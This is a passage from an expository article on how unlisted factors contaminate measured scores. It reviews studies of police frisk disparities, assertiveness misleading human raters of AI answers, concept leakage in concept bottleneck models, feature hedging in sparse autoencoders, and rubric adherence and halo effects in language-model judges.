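But the controls included the boxes that officers ticked on a standard form after each stop, such as "furtive movements". Jung and colleagues point out that such features correlate with race but are poor predictors of whether someone has a weapon. They therefore replaced all the controls with a single one, the estimated chance that a frisk would turn up a weapon, given everything on record about the person and the stop. They built this estimate from about a million stops in 2008 and 2009, applied it to the 1.2 million stops from the next two years, and compared people with the same estimated risk. Black and Hispanic pedestrians had about twice the odds of being frisked as white pedestrians with the same estimated risk. This gap is larger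 than the raw one because the white people officers stopped were more likely to have weapons (2.7%, against 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic people).

They also checked the method on ten million artificial stops in which race played no direct part in the decision to frisk. The correct risk-adjusted ratios were 1.6 for Black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians. Their method recovered both almost exactly from a sample, while the regression with every control showed hardly any difference between the groups.

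One objection is that officers may notice signs of danger that they don't record, which would make the risk estimates wrong. Jung and colleagues tested this by supposing a hidden trait that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and the disparities remained. Another objection is that police might have good reasons to frisk low-risk people in some neighbourhoods. Controlling for location lowered the Hispanic ratio from 1.9 to 1.6 but left the Black ratio at 2.0.

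A company can accurately record whether someone has a diploma, but "furtive movements" is an officer's judgement, chosen from a fixed list, of behaviour he saw. This matters to an auditor because, if officers see the same movement as more furtive when a Black person makes it, race affects the judgement itself, just as formality affects the lender's field. Jung and colleagues don't show that this happened, and their argument doesn't depend on it, since controlling for an accurately recorded but irrelevant factor would also shrink the gap.

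An auditor of an AI system can avoid the error by distinguishing the system's inputs from its outputs. She should control for other features of the application that correlate with formality. If she wants to measure the total effect of formality, she should not control for scores the system produced, because formality may have some of its effect through those scores.

Sometimes the harmful control is built into the data. Police records cover only people whom officers stopped, and race may affect who gets stopped. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) finds that, among recorded encounters, police were 29% more likely to use force against Black people than against white people. After adjusting for who gets stopped, the estimated effect is much larger, and in several precincts the risk for Black people is more than 30 times that for white people.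 Those extreme figures depend on comparing stops with census counts of residents, which can be very inaccurate where most people are passing through. The same kind of selection could mislead an auditor who saw only the applications that passed an automated first screening.

### How assertive answers hide factual errors

The New York data contain no independent record of how people moved, so nobody can measure how much race affected what officers saw. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had an independent record for people's grades of AI answers. They deliberately changed an unlisted quality, collected scores for listed ones, and compared those scores with more careful measurements.

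The unlisted quality was assertiveness. Five language models of the time summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some answers cautious and uncertain, as if the model did not know the topic, and others authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers who could not see the instructions marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error, including factual errors. They were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A separate group rated how assertive the answers sounded, and their ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

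The instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers really contained. The researchers therefore labelled 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, and used these labels as an estimate of the truth. In the terms used here, the crowdworkers' marks are the reported score s and the researchers' labels are the reference score for c:

| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
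|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had about twice the error rate of the cautious ones, but crowdworkers found errors in less than a third as many assertive answers as cautious ones. Someone with only the crowdworkers' marks would have concluded that the assertive answers were the most accurate. Crowdworkers also marked fewer assertive answers than cautious ones as misrepresenting the request (2.6% against 8.5%), while the researchers marked more (19.3% against 14.6%).

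λ has to be measured with the true value held fixed. Here, raising assertiveness also changed factual accuracy, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The error rate marked by crowdworkers fell by 4.9 percentage points, but the true error rate apparently rose by 12.1, so their marks moved about 17 points relative to the truth. An experimenter who assumed the instruction affected only tone would have counted just the 4.9-point fall and greatly underestimated the contamination.

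The reference scores came from the researchers who proposed the hypothesis, and who concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The scores also covered only a subset of the 1,500 answers. Factual accuracy was also hard to judge. In an earlier part of the study, crowdworkers agreed with one another less about it than about any other kind of error. Still, only a very large bias in the researchers' labels could reverse a gap this size.

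Assertiveness had no significant effect on crowdworkers' judgements of relevance or formatting once the researchers excluded refusals, which the cautious instruction had raised from 3.5% of answers to 24%. Unlike assertiveness, the complexity of the language had no significant effect on how many factual errors crowdworkers marked, although the researchers found more errors in the simple answers.

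The study doesn't show what share of an unlisted reason's effect the listed scores absorb. Overall quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertive answers earned higher ratings or good answers sounded more assertive. They did find that checking for listed errors affects the overall rating. For almost every kind of error, overall scores from crowdworkers who had checked for specific errors correlated more strongly with the errors than scores from people who had rated only quality. Regressing overall scores on sub-scores from the same person may therefore make a list of criteria look more complete than it would be for someone who had never seen the list.

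## Do models trained to reason through named concepts store missing concepts in them?

Hosking and colleagues had to label hundreds of answers by hand to estimate what their crowdworkers should have marked. Researchers who study concept bottleneck models usually don't have to do this, because their datasets include the true value of every listed concept. They can also delete a concept from the list, retrain the model and look for the deleted information in the remaining concepts' scores.

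### How a concept bottleneck model learns

The first stage of such a model, the encoder, usually scores each listed concept between 0 and 1, and users read this score as the probability that the concept is present. The second stage, the label predictor, turns those scores into a prediction, such as a bird's species. It is often a weighted sum of the scores.

Training adjusts both parts to make a loss, or measure of error, as small as possible. The concept loss compares the scores with the true concept values, and the task loss compares the predicted species with the real one. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* describes three ways of using them:

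| Training | The encoder minimises | The label predictor minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | concept loss | task loss, given the true concept values |
| Sequential | concept loss | task loss, given the encoder's scores |
| Joint | w × concept loss + task loss | the same sum |

In joint training, the weight w sets how much concept accuracy counts. If w is zero, nothing ties the concept scores to their names, and the model is an ordinary black box.

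A soft model passes its concept scores to the label predictor unchanged. A hard model first converts each score to 0 or 1, and its developers train the concept predictor and label predictor independently.

### Why an incomplete list makes leakage pay

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), illustrate the problem with a model that classifies cats and dogs. Suppose the only listed concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concept values can't distinguish them. But the encoder receives the whole image, and it can learn to score fur slightly above tail for a cat and slightly below it for a dog. The label predictor can then tell them apart by comparing the two scores.

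As an invented example, suppose half the pictures are cats and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the truth. If the encoder gives both concepts 0.99 for every picture, the label predictor has to guess, and its task loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 per picture. Now suppose the encoder lowers the tail score to 0.97 for cats and the fur score to 0.97 for dogs. The concept loss rises by about 0.02 per picture, and a flexible label predictor can bring the task loss close to zero. Joint training favours this exchange unless w is above about 34. With a smaller difference, 0.99 against 0.985, it would favour the exchange up to a w of about 137.

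Both scores still round to 1, the correct value, so a concept accuracy check would not detect a problem. But the fur score is contaminated, because it varies with the species even when the amount of fur is the same. Rounding the scores would destroy this extra information. Independent training would remove the training pressure to encode it, since the task loss never reaches the encoder.

Sequential training also keeps the task loss away from the encoder, but it doesn't stop leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model on handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", using data that contained no fours or fives. Both concepts were therefore false for every image and could not help tell odd digits from even ones. The label predictor still got 69% right, where guessing would get 50%. Digits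 that aren't fours resemble a four to different degrees, and the label predictor learned to use those differences as information about which digit it was seeing, even though the encoder hadn't been trained to supply it.

A second experiment tested joint training with a concept missing. The inputs depended on three independent yes-or-no facts, and the task was to say whether at least two were true, but the concept list named only two of them. A network trained on the true values of those two had an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.875, the highest possible from those two facts alone. The jointly trained concept model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores predicted the missing third fact with an AUC of about 0.75, and the label predictor's weights made one of the listed concepts look more important than it was.

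Training put the missing fact into the listed scores even though the three facts were independent. Omitted variable bias requires a correlation, so it can't explain this result. An auditor therefore can't rule out contamination by showing that a missing consideration is uncorrelated with everything on the list.

Havasi and colleagues measured the damage on CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They used 112 concepts and counted a photograph as correct only if the model got every concept right:

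| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, w = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, w = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, w = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, predicting each concept in light of the earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The third model names the species correctly in 82% of photographs but gets every concept right in only 0.1% of them. The concept list was complete by the researchers' measure, so leakage can occur without a missing concept. The last row suggests that hard models lose accuracy partly because they predict each concept separately, ignoring relationships between concepts, such as that an animal with scales is unlikely to have fur.

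In an informal experiment on the same photographs, the extra information was mostly in the scores of low-entropy concepts. These concepts are nearly always absent or nearly always present, so their scores otherwise carry little information. The strength of this pattern varied a lot between models. Models that started from the same pretrained network encoded the extra information so similarly that one model's label predictor worked fairly well on another's scores.

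Models that round each concept score to yes or no, and learn the concepts separately from the task, avoid most of this contamination but not all of it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless binary concepts can together capture a lot about an image. An encoder can also learn a misleading cue from its data without being trained on the task. If it has learned to recognise webbed feet partly by the water around them, its score is contaminated even after rounding. The crowdworkers who overlooked factual errors in assertive answers were also giving yes-or-no marks, and nobody had trained them to predict an overall grade.

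### Measuring leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* defines two scores for leakage. Write cᵢ for the true value of a concept, ĉᵢ for the score the model gives it and y for the correct label. The concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here I(ĉᵢ; y) is the mutual information between the score and the label, and H(y) is the label's entropy, the total information needed to determine it. CTL measures how much more information the score gives about the label than the concept's true value does, as a share of H(y). In the example with cats and dogs, the true value of "fur" gives no information about the species, while the contaminated score determines it completely, so CTL is 1, the maximum.

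The interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison between two concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

The measure is positive when two concept scores predict each other better than the true concepts predict each other. The study's example is cancer diagnosis, where a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) correlates with its stage (how far it has spread). Doctors define the two separately and need to assess them that way, so a grade score that has absorbed information about stage would mislead them.

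The researchers used a third measure, the intervention score, to check the other two. They replaced all of a model's concept scores with the true values and measured its label predictor's accuracy. They then subtracted this from the accuracy of a label predictor of the same type trained on the true values from the start. A model whose scores represent the concepts they are named after should have an intervention score of zero.

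They chose pairs of models that looked almost the same on the usual tests. The first dataset is a small table of numbers with the same two-out-of-three task as before, and the other two consist of computer-drawn shapes. A logit model is a soft model whose scores can be any number instead of a probability:

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
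| TabularToy | Soft, w = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logit, w = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, w = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logit, w = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, w = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, w = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

Both models in the last pair get every concept and every label right. But when the researchers gave the second one the true concept values, its label accuracy fell to about 33%. Its label predictor depended on small differences between scores that round to the same value, and the true values don't contain those differences. Concept accuracy doesn't reflect these differences because it depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls.

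In all three pairs, CTL and ICL together identified the leakier model. Across six versions of the datasets, CTL's correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, and ICL's was usually lower. The study treats a bad intervention score as certain evidence of leakage and a good one as weak evidence against it.

The formulas can miss leakage in a poorly learned concept because their values can't go below zero. The score for such a concept contains less information about the label than the true concept does, and this loss can cancel out any information that has leaked in. All three measures also require reference scores for the concepts.

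### What happened when researchers removed concepts

The same study then tested incomplete lists by removing one of TabularToy's three concepts, two of the five in dSprites and two of the six in 3dshapes. It trained soft models jointly with low, medium and high values of w. Across the three datasets and three values of w, the models with incomplete lists leaked more than those with complete lists in eight of nine comparisons.

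At low and medium w, the increase was large. At high w, CTL was typically about the same as with a complete list, but ICL was still clearly higher, probably because two scores become more similar when both carry the same missing concept.

The accuracy of the models at high w suggests how much use they made of the leaked information:

| Dataset | Concepts removed | Label predictor trained on true values of the rest | Soft model | Hard model |
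|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 1 of 3 | 78.6% | 79.9% | 78.7% |
| dSprites | 2 of 5 | 74.9% | 68.2% | 70.1% |
| 3dshapes | 2 of 6 | 65.5% | 67.5% | 65.3% |

With complete lists, the middle column would be 100% throughout. The soft model for TabularToy does slightly better than the true values allow, which suggests that it is using leaked information, but the gain is only about one point, whereas Mahinpei and colleagues' model was almost perfect on a similar task. Strict concept supervision evidently keeps out most of the missing information, but not all of it. Leakage levelled off above zero as w rose, and above about 10 the models began to learn the task badly or to leak more again.

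Finding leakage doesn't prove that a concept is missing. The researchers also tested models with complete concept lists, but gave them a linear label predictor and a task that no linear rule could solve. Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons, and here it improved accuracy a lot. On 3dshapes, the soft model got 99.8% right and the hard model 85.4%. The encoder had in effect done the label predictor's computation and put the results into the concept scores.

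The researchers used small artificial datasets so that they could control every relationship in them. The exact figures therefore won't carry over to medical images or loan applications, but the direction of the effect probably will, because it follows from the training loss.

The researchers' harshest criticism is of concept embedding models, which they concluded are not interpretable. These models give each concept a vector of numbers instead of one score. Training only requires the vector to predict its concept, so the vector can also hold other information. In every configuration the researchers tried, the vectors clustered by the correct label as well as by the concept. Stricter concept supervision reduces leakage in ordinary concept models, but in these models it increased the information each vector held about the other concepts.

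### The case for leakage

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, lead author of the work that introduced concept embedding models, takes the opposite view in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. He argues that incomplete lists are normal, because labelling concepts is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Accurate scores for the listed concepts cannot, by definition, contain what the list leaves out, so a developer must either let that information in some other way or accept a worse model. He thinks few people would accept the worse model.

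He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Divide what the model stores for each concept into the part that changes when a user corrects the concept and a remainder, and let R be all the remainders together. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

so the remainders must hold everything about the label that the input contains and the listed concepts don't. The second, localisation, is that what a concept itself reveals about the label must sit in the part that a correction changes. To encourage both, he adds an intervention loss to training, which is the task loss after replacing every concept score with its true value.

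He tested this on CUB with a list of only 22 concepts. His hybrid model had 22 named scores and 500 extra unnamed ones that could hold anything. It identified 73.3% of birds correctly, against 47.6% for an independently trained model with the same 22 concepts. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the other model's (a mean AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%), and correcting them helped more.

He also compared the five scores with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid model shared 4.3 of its five with the independently trained model. Two independently trained models with different random starting points shared 4.5, and a hybrid model trained without the intervention loss shared 2.0. He concludes that the hybrid model uses concepts in much the same way as a model that everyone accepts as interpretable.

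This evidence is weaker than it looks. Hundreds of unnamed scores can matter a great deal together even if each has a small weight, and the extra 26 points of accuracy must come from something other than the true values of 22 concepts. The similar AUCs are not very reassuring either. AUC measures only whether birds with a concept score higher than birds without it, so it can stay high while small differences within each group carry other information.

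Espinosa Zarlenga also defines leakage more broadly than absorption. He counts any route around the listed concepts, including separate unnamed scores. But an unlisted consideration that acts through a separate channel isn't absorbed, because its influence doesn't appear under the name of a listed one. His most impressive model could store the missing information in such a channel.

He concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when the list is incomplete, unless their training includes the intervention loss. He also accepts that leakage may make models more likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data, but sets this aside as a problem all neural networks share.

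### Corrections that make the answer worse

Later in 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga worked with some of his critics to test whether benign leakage is harmless. Their paper, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), proves that a model can come as close as you like to meeting both conditions and still get worse, by any amount, when a user corrects a mistake.

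The proof uses a small example with one listed concept, C, and one unlisted concept, U. Each is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the correct answer is C + bU, where b can be any number above 1 (here, 3). The model's score for C is occasionally wrong. The model also has an unnamed channel, which is 1 if that score differs from U and 0 if they match. The label predictor recovers U by comparing the channel with the score.

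Suppose C and U are both 1, so the correct answer is 4, and the model mistakenly scores C as 0. The score differs from U, so the channel holds 1. From a score of 0 and a channel of 1, the label predictor correctly infers that U is 1 and predicts 0 + 3 = 3, which is off by one. A user then corrects the score to 1. The channel still holds 1, so the label predictor infers that U differs from the score and must be 0. It predicts 1, which is off by three. Correcting the concept therefore made the answer worse, and a larger b would have increased the error further.

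Verghese and colleagues then looked for the same thing in real models. They built 80 different lists of 50 CUB concepts and trained hybrid models on each, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They paid most attention to partial corrections, because no busy expert will check all 50 concepts. Harm here means that the average task loss is higher than before any correction:

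| Training | Change in loss after correcting everything | Orders with a harmful point on the way | Average loss increase at the worst point |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the intervention loss | −0.0019 | 91.2% | 0.0054 |
| With the intervention loss and a penalty for harmful steps | not above zero on average in the simulations | 51.4% | 0.0004 |

Without the intervention loss or the penalty, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 on average. The intervention loss works as Espinosa Zarlenga designed it to when the user corrects every concept, but it still allows some harm when the user stops partway, as most will. The penalty removes most of the remaining harm. Accuracy stayed at about 78% in all three versions.

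The 91.2% figure counts any increase in loss, however slight, and the typical increase was tiny. But these are averages over many photographs, and a small average can include a few cases in which a correct fix ruins the answer. Harm was also greater when the list left more of the task unexplained. The intervention loss also made the concept scores slightly less accurate, raising their mean squared error from 0.141 to 0.156.

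### Accuracy or oversight

Espinosa Zarlenga is right that a model with an incomplete list of concepts needs information from outside the list to be accurate. His argument about explanation is less convincing. He says that an overseer loses nothing by choosing a leaky model when the list is incomplete, because even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions.

That is true of the correct label but not of the model's decision. A hard model's decision depends only on its binary concepts, so they fully explain it, even when it is wrong. In the reptile collection, where the list contains only "four legs" and "tail", a hard model will confuse lizards with salamanders, and an overseer who reads its two concepts can see why. A leaky model will classify the animals correctly, but the overseer will read that it did so because of four legs and a tail, which both animals have.

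For oversight, then, the critics of leakage into named scores have the better case. Partial explanations are useful, as Espinosa Zarlenga says, but only if each part is correct, and a contaminated score is not. A hospital might still prefer a model that is right 73% of the time to one that is right 48% of the time, but it would need to know which scores it could trust and how much of the decision they covered.

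The choice between accuracy and avoiding leakage is easier when the list is complete. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) describes a model with binary concepts that accounts for which concepts tend to occur together. It identified 72.4% of the CUB birds, against 67.5% for a soft model and 67.3% for an ordinary hard one, and Park found no sign of leakage. But its predictions depend on the image only through the listed concepts, so it cannot supply a missing one.

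### Giving the missing information its own channel

When the list is incomplete, a developer can add a residual channel (or side channel), a set of unnamed scores that feed into the label predictor alongside the named ones. Havasi and colleagues combined such a channel with hard concepts. The named concepts stay binary, so they can hold little extra information, and the residual channel can carry what the list leaves out.

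They tried this on hospital records, using concepts such as "severe fever" to predict a score that warns staff when a patient is deteriorating. When they listed only some of the concepts, the hard model with a residual channel was as accurate as a leaky soft model. Without the channel, it was only as accurate as an ordinary hard model. They infer that the channel holds exactly the information that the soft model leaks. We would expect equal accuracy if they were right, but it doesn't quite prove that they are. Correcting the named concepts also remained effective.

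The channel gives an overseer a way to estimate how much the list leaves out. Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score,

I(y;c) / I(y;c,x)

which is the share of the available information about the label that the listed concepts contain. It is 1 for a complete list and 0 for the two reptile concepts. They estimate it by comparing the model's predictions with and without the channel. A developer can also switch the channel off for decisions that the listed concepts must fully explain, and accept the loss of accuracy.

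The main drawback is that nobody knows what the unnamed scores mean. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* warns that a model may rely on them so heavily that it becomes a black box again, despite its listed concepts. The unnamed scores also don't reliably capture the right information if training is joint and the named scores are soft. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unnamed score to their model with two listed concepts, it did not consistently pick up the missing fact, and sometimes it held information about the listed concepts instead.

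Havasi and colleagues' full model also took longer to train on the hospital data, about two and a half hours compared with eight minutes for a soft model. Much of the difference came from predicting the concepts in sequence. On the bird photographs, adding the channel to a model that already predicted them in sequence lengthened training by only about 6%.

Ideally, the developer would find out what the channel contains and add it to the list. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (*Concept frustration*, 2026) propose looking for contradictions among the listed concepts. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distance to each pole. On the Earth's surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. But if the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances shrink, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

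Their method takes two listed concepts and a feature that another network has found without human labels, and checks whether the three relationships among them are consistent. If the two concepts oppose each other but the feature pushes both the same way, something may be missing from the list. In 50 simulations, the method found significantly more contradiction in a round world than in a flat one, but only when the researchers measured the relationships by their effect on the prediction rather than by a plain geometric comparison.

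### When the dictionary is too small

A network called a sparse autoencoder finds those features. It learns a dictionary of directions, called latents, and describes each pattern of activity inside another model as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each latent stands for one thing. Nobody names the latents in advance, so one might hope they avoid the problem with human lists.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that they don't. If the dictionary has fewer latents than the model has features, and the features are correlated, a latent for one feature will also contain some of another that has no latent of its own. (Researchers on sparse autoencoders use "feature absorption" for a different fault, in which a latent for something specific stops a more general one from responding.)

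The cause is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the sum of latents is from the original activity. One of their examples has a single latent and two features of equal strength. The first feature occurs alone in 30% of cases and with the second in another 10%, and the second never occurs alone. A latent that points exactly at the first feature misses the second whenever both occur, which gives an average squared error of 0.10. If the latent contains about 0.3 of the second feature for every unit of the first, it is slightly wrong when the first occurs alone but much closer when both occur. The average error falls to 0.07, so training favors the impure latent.

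The sign of the mixing follows the same rule as omitted variable bias. If two features tend to occur together, the latent for one contains a positive amount of the other, and if they tend to occur apart, the amount is negative. When the features were independent, the latent did not mix them. This makes hedging more predictable than leakage in a jointly trained concept model, where even an unrelated concept can end up in a score because it improves task performance.

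Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in real language models by adding 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continuing training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents learned, they should lose those parts, and they did, by more than chance would explain. In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web page code. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link to style sheets.

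Hedging was much worse in small dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred in the largest one tested, which had 65,536. An auditor who uses a sparse autoencoder to look for a concept missing from a human list may therefore find it mixed into the latent for a different one.

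## Do rubric scores given by language models reflect qualities the rubric leaves out?

A language-model judge usually scores each criterion in its rubric and then gives an overall verdict. Unlike a concept bottleneck model, it can base that verdict on something other than the scores. An auditor can regress the verdicts on the scores to estimate how closely the two are related.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) did this with Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. For each request, a judge compared a model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. It rated the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count for that task, and chose one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The prompt told judges not to use any other criterion, not to favour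 longer answers, and not to let one criterion affect the score for another.

For each judge, the researchers fitted

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

where o is the verdict, the f's are the five scores and ε is the residual. They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. They call the higher of the two R² values schematic adherence:

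| Judge | R², plain scores | R², with squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 | 87.4–90.5% |

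All of these models are old now, so the figures say little about today's judges, but the method still applies.

### What schematic adherence can and cannot reveal

Feuer and colleagues interpret the unexplained variance in verdicts as judges departing from their own rubric. Some of it may instead come from judges following the prompt's instruction to choose new weights for each task. The regression gives each judge only one set of weights. Suppose correctness and style scores are uncorrelated, and a judge decides half the tasks entirely on correctness and the other half entirely on style. The regression gives each score a weight of 0.5 and has an R² of only 0.5, although the scores determine every verdict. In the terms used here, this is a shifting weight, and the unlisted consideration that shifts it is what the request is about.

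The changing-weights explanation works only if the scores are fairly distinct. If correctness and style had a correlation of 0.93, the same judge's R² would be 0.965, because it would hardly matter which score the judge used. The researchers found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. If the scores are that similar within individual judgments, and not just in models' average results, changing weights can't explain much of the residual.

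The figures for DeepSeek need more caution because the researchers' software couldn't extract about 13 to 17% of the model's criterion scores when it judged without reasoning. The software recorded each missing score as a tie. If it missed a score but extracted the verdict, measured adherence would fall for a reason unrelated to how DeepSeek decides.

Even taken at face value, a residual of 90% shows the auditor that most of what moved the verdict did not appear in the listed scores, so it isn't evidence of absorption. The 26% for GPT-4o-mini is harder to interpret. The model could have scored each criterion accurately and then followed its scores, or it could have let an unlisted quality, such as a confident tone, raise both the scores and the verdict. In the loan example, the model with the accurate field had an R² of 0.89 and the one with the contaminated field had an R² of 1. An auditor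 who used adherence to choose the most honest judge could therefore pick the most contaminated one.

Adherence also depends on how much the verdicts are averaged first. Arena-Hard Auto converts its verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which rank models by how often and how clearly they win. The five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in these ratings, so the rubric would look almost perfectly complete to someone who saw only the leaderboard. But averaging over hundreds of requests removes influences that vary from one answer to the next, while keeping any bias that favours the same models every time.

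### Halo

The correlations above 0.93 suggest that judges form one overall impression of an answer and score all five qualities from it. Teachers and managers show a similar pattern, called the halo effect, when a good overall impression raises every sub-score they give. But high correlations alone don't prove a halo effect, because the qualities tend to occur together. Someone who writes well-organised essays probably also makes fewer grammatical mistakes.

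Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two by auditing 12 judges on 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which has five official competencies, and 1,400 were English essays from the public ASAP collection. He registered his hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

To measure what he calls residual halo, Sunkavalli used a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. He subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones and put the differences on a common scale. For each judge, he then correlated the differences on one competency with those on another, and averaged the correlations over all pairs of competencies. The average is positive if a judge that scores an essay higher than predicted on one competency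 also tends to score it higher than predicted on the others.

On the Brazilian essays, the judges' halo averaged 0.264, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49. The registered comparison was with trained human raters, whose pooled halo on two sets of ASAP essays was 0.148. The judges therefore appeared to have more halo than people, by slightly more than the 0.10 threshold Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the pooled figure combined raters with almost no halo on one set and raters at 0.26 on the other, and the people and judges had scored different essays, in different languages, on different criteria.

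So he had the judges score the same ASAP essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to everyone's scores on each set:

| Essay set | Judges, median | Judges, range | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the second check, the judges appeared to show less halo than people. Sunkavalli treats this as the better estimate but considers the question unresolved. He acknowledges that he might not have run the second check if the first had given the opposite result.

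Another reason to be cautious about the reversal is that comparing the human raters with the judges in a single model may be unfair to the humans. The same raters' halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 when he modelled their scores alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when he included the judges. This is probably because the model estimates an essay's quality from everyone's scores, and the judges outnumbered the people. If a human rater liked an essay more than the judges did, her scores would then be above the prediction on every trait, which would count as halo even if she had considered each trait separately.

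### Why halo does not prove an unlisted cause

Suppose a judge scores essays on grammar and argument, and in this collection the two are really uncorrelated. If the judge adds half a point to both scores for each unit of neat formatting, which the rubric doesn't mention, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.2. But they will have the same correlation if the judge ignores formatting and adds about a fifth of a point to the argument score for each unit of good grammar. (All three qualities have a standard deviation of one here, and formatting is unrelated to the other two.)

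In the second case, one listed quality has affected the score for another. A student told that her argument was strong would still be misled, but the score hides no unlisted reason, and adding criteria to the rubric wouldn't help. The auditor can distinguish the two cases only if she measures formatting or has reference scores for grammar and argument.

A low halo figure doesn't rule out contamination by an unlisted quality. If neat formatting raised only the grammar score, it wouldn't make the two scores more similar, so it wouldn't cause halo. Sunkavalli's measure would also miss an influence that affected every rater in the same way. If they all rewarded long essays, his statistical model would count length as part of an essay's quality and subtract it with the rest.

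### Scoring one criterion at a time

One way to reduce halo is to ask for each score in a separate call, so that the judge's other scores are not in its context. Sunkavalli tested this with the six cheapest judges on the Brazilian essays. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed less halo. About half of the halo therefore seems to have come from producing the scores together.

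Unlisted qualities can still influence separate scores, because the judge reads the whole essay each time. Neat formatting, for example, can raise the grammar score in one call and the argument score in the next. Some of the remaining halo might come from such influences, and some from a judge's disagreement with the others about how good an essay is.

Feuer and colleagues found that scoring each dimension separately changed the raw scores a great deal but left the ranking of models largely the same. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave judges role-play dialogues with up to 20 known faults. Judges that scored every dimension at once never reported more than about 15 faults. Judges that scored one dimension at a time didn't have this limit, but they reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none.

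In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) mainly tested whether cheap classifiers could replace language-model judges. On 5,003 human-labeled judgments, they reached the same conclusions whether the judges read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric.

They also found that, on criteria with more than two levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. For one collection of assistant replies, average agreement was 0.66 among judges and 0.31 between judges and human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Shared contamination could cause this, but so could noisy labels, a common tendency to score low, or conventions that the human raters followed and the rubric didn't state. Whatever the cause, a second judge may make the same mistake as the first, so an auditor should check its scores before using them as reference scores.

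### Do judges reward length?

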